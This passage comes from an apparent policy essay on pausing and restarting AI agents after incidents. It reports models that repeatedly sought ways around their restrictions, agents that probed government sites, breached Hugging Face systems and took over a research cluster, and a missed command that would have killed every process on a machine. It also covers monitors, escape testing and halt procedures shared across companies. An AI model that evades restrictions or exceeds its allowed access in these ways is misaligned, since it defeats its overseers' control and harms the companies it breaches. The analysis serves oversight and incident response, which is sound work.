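OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more careful restart. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods had repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI then turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The user can then inspect the paused session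 and let it continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

This restart addressed some of the causes as well as the damage. The evidence is still limited, because OpenAI doesn't report how many actions the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised, and the replays covered only known failures. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if it had not timed out. The user who decides whether to continue also has an interest in finishing the job. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately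 conservative and later tuned it to interrupt less often. Such tuning is sensible if each change is based on a count of wrongful pauses, but risky if it is mainly a response to complaints.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It had teams of agents try to escape from the strengthened environment, fixed the weaknesses they found, and improved its shutdown systems. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

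This is a better test than waiting to see whether a rebuilt system misbehaves, but it mainly tests the agents' containment. METR wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes, and it acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. Restarting sooner may be reasonable if the containment is strong enough, but the operator should then expect the agents to keep probing it.

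### Workflows that span several companies

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but couldn't stop them at their source. On 13 July it locked them out and asked Modal, a cloud company, to lock them out of a customer's environment they were also using. Hugging Face then disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials. If Hugging Face had known whom to call on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents before they took over the research cluster.

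Ordinary business workflows have the same division of authority. If the office's travel agent sends a request to a rail company's booking agent, the office can withdraw the request and the rail company can stop the purchase, but neither controls the other's agents. Companies could agree that any one of them may halt the whole workflow, but if each of five companies wrongly halts 1% of runs and their errors are independent, 4.9% of runs stop needlessly. Requiring three companies to agree would almost eliminate these halts, but a cascade could spread while they confer.

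Each company should be allowed to cut its own links immediately, without asking anyone. It should then tell its partners which outputs it considers faulty, so that they can trace those outputs in their own records. Both companies should have to agree before a link reopens, because the one that caused the fault may be too quick to declare it fixed. They also need to agree in advance on whom to contact at night and who pays for a wrongful halt. Otherwise, staff who suspect a fault may hesitate to cut off a partner.

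### Records that would settle the dispute

For every serious alarm, companies could publish when it fired, when a person first made a decision, when someone ordered a halt, and when the last affected agent stopped. They should include alarms that led to no halt, like the one on 27 June. If people usually decide before the first irreversible action, human review is fast enough for that kind of work; otherwise, the work needs automatic holds.

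Operators should also publish how many halts outside reviewers later judged wrong, the number of healthy runs, and the harm from delay. They should report automatic and human halts separately, since comparing the two is fair only when the alarms were similar. For non-urgent work, an operator could randomly assign each alarm either to an immediate hold or to a person who first decides whether to halt, then compare the total harm.

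The most useful figure for comparing restart methods is how often the same fault returns within, say, 30 days. A single company will rarely have enough cases for this comparison, so companies would have to pool their records.
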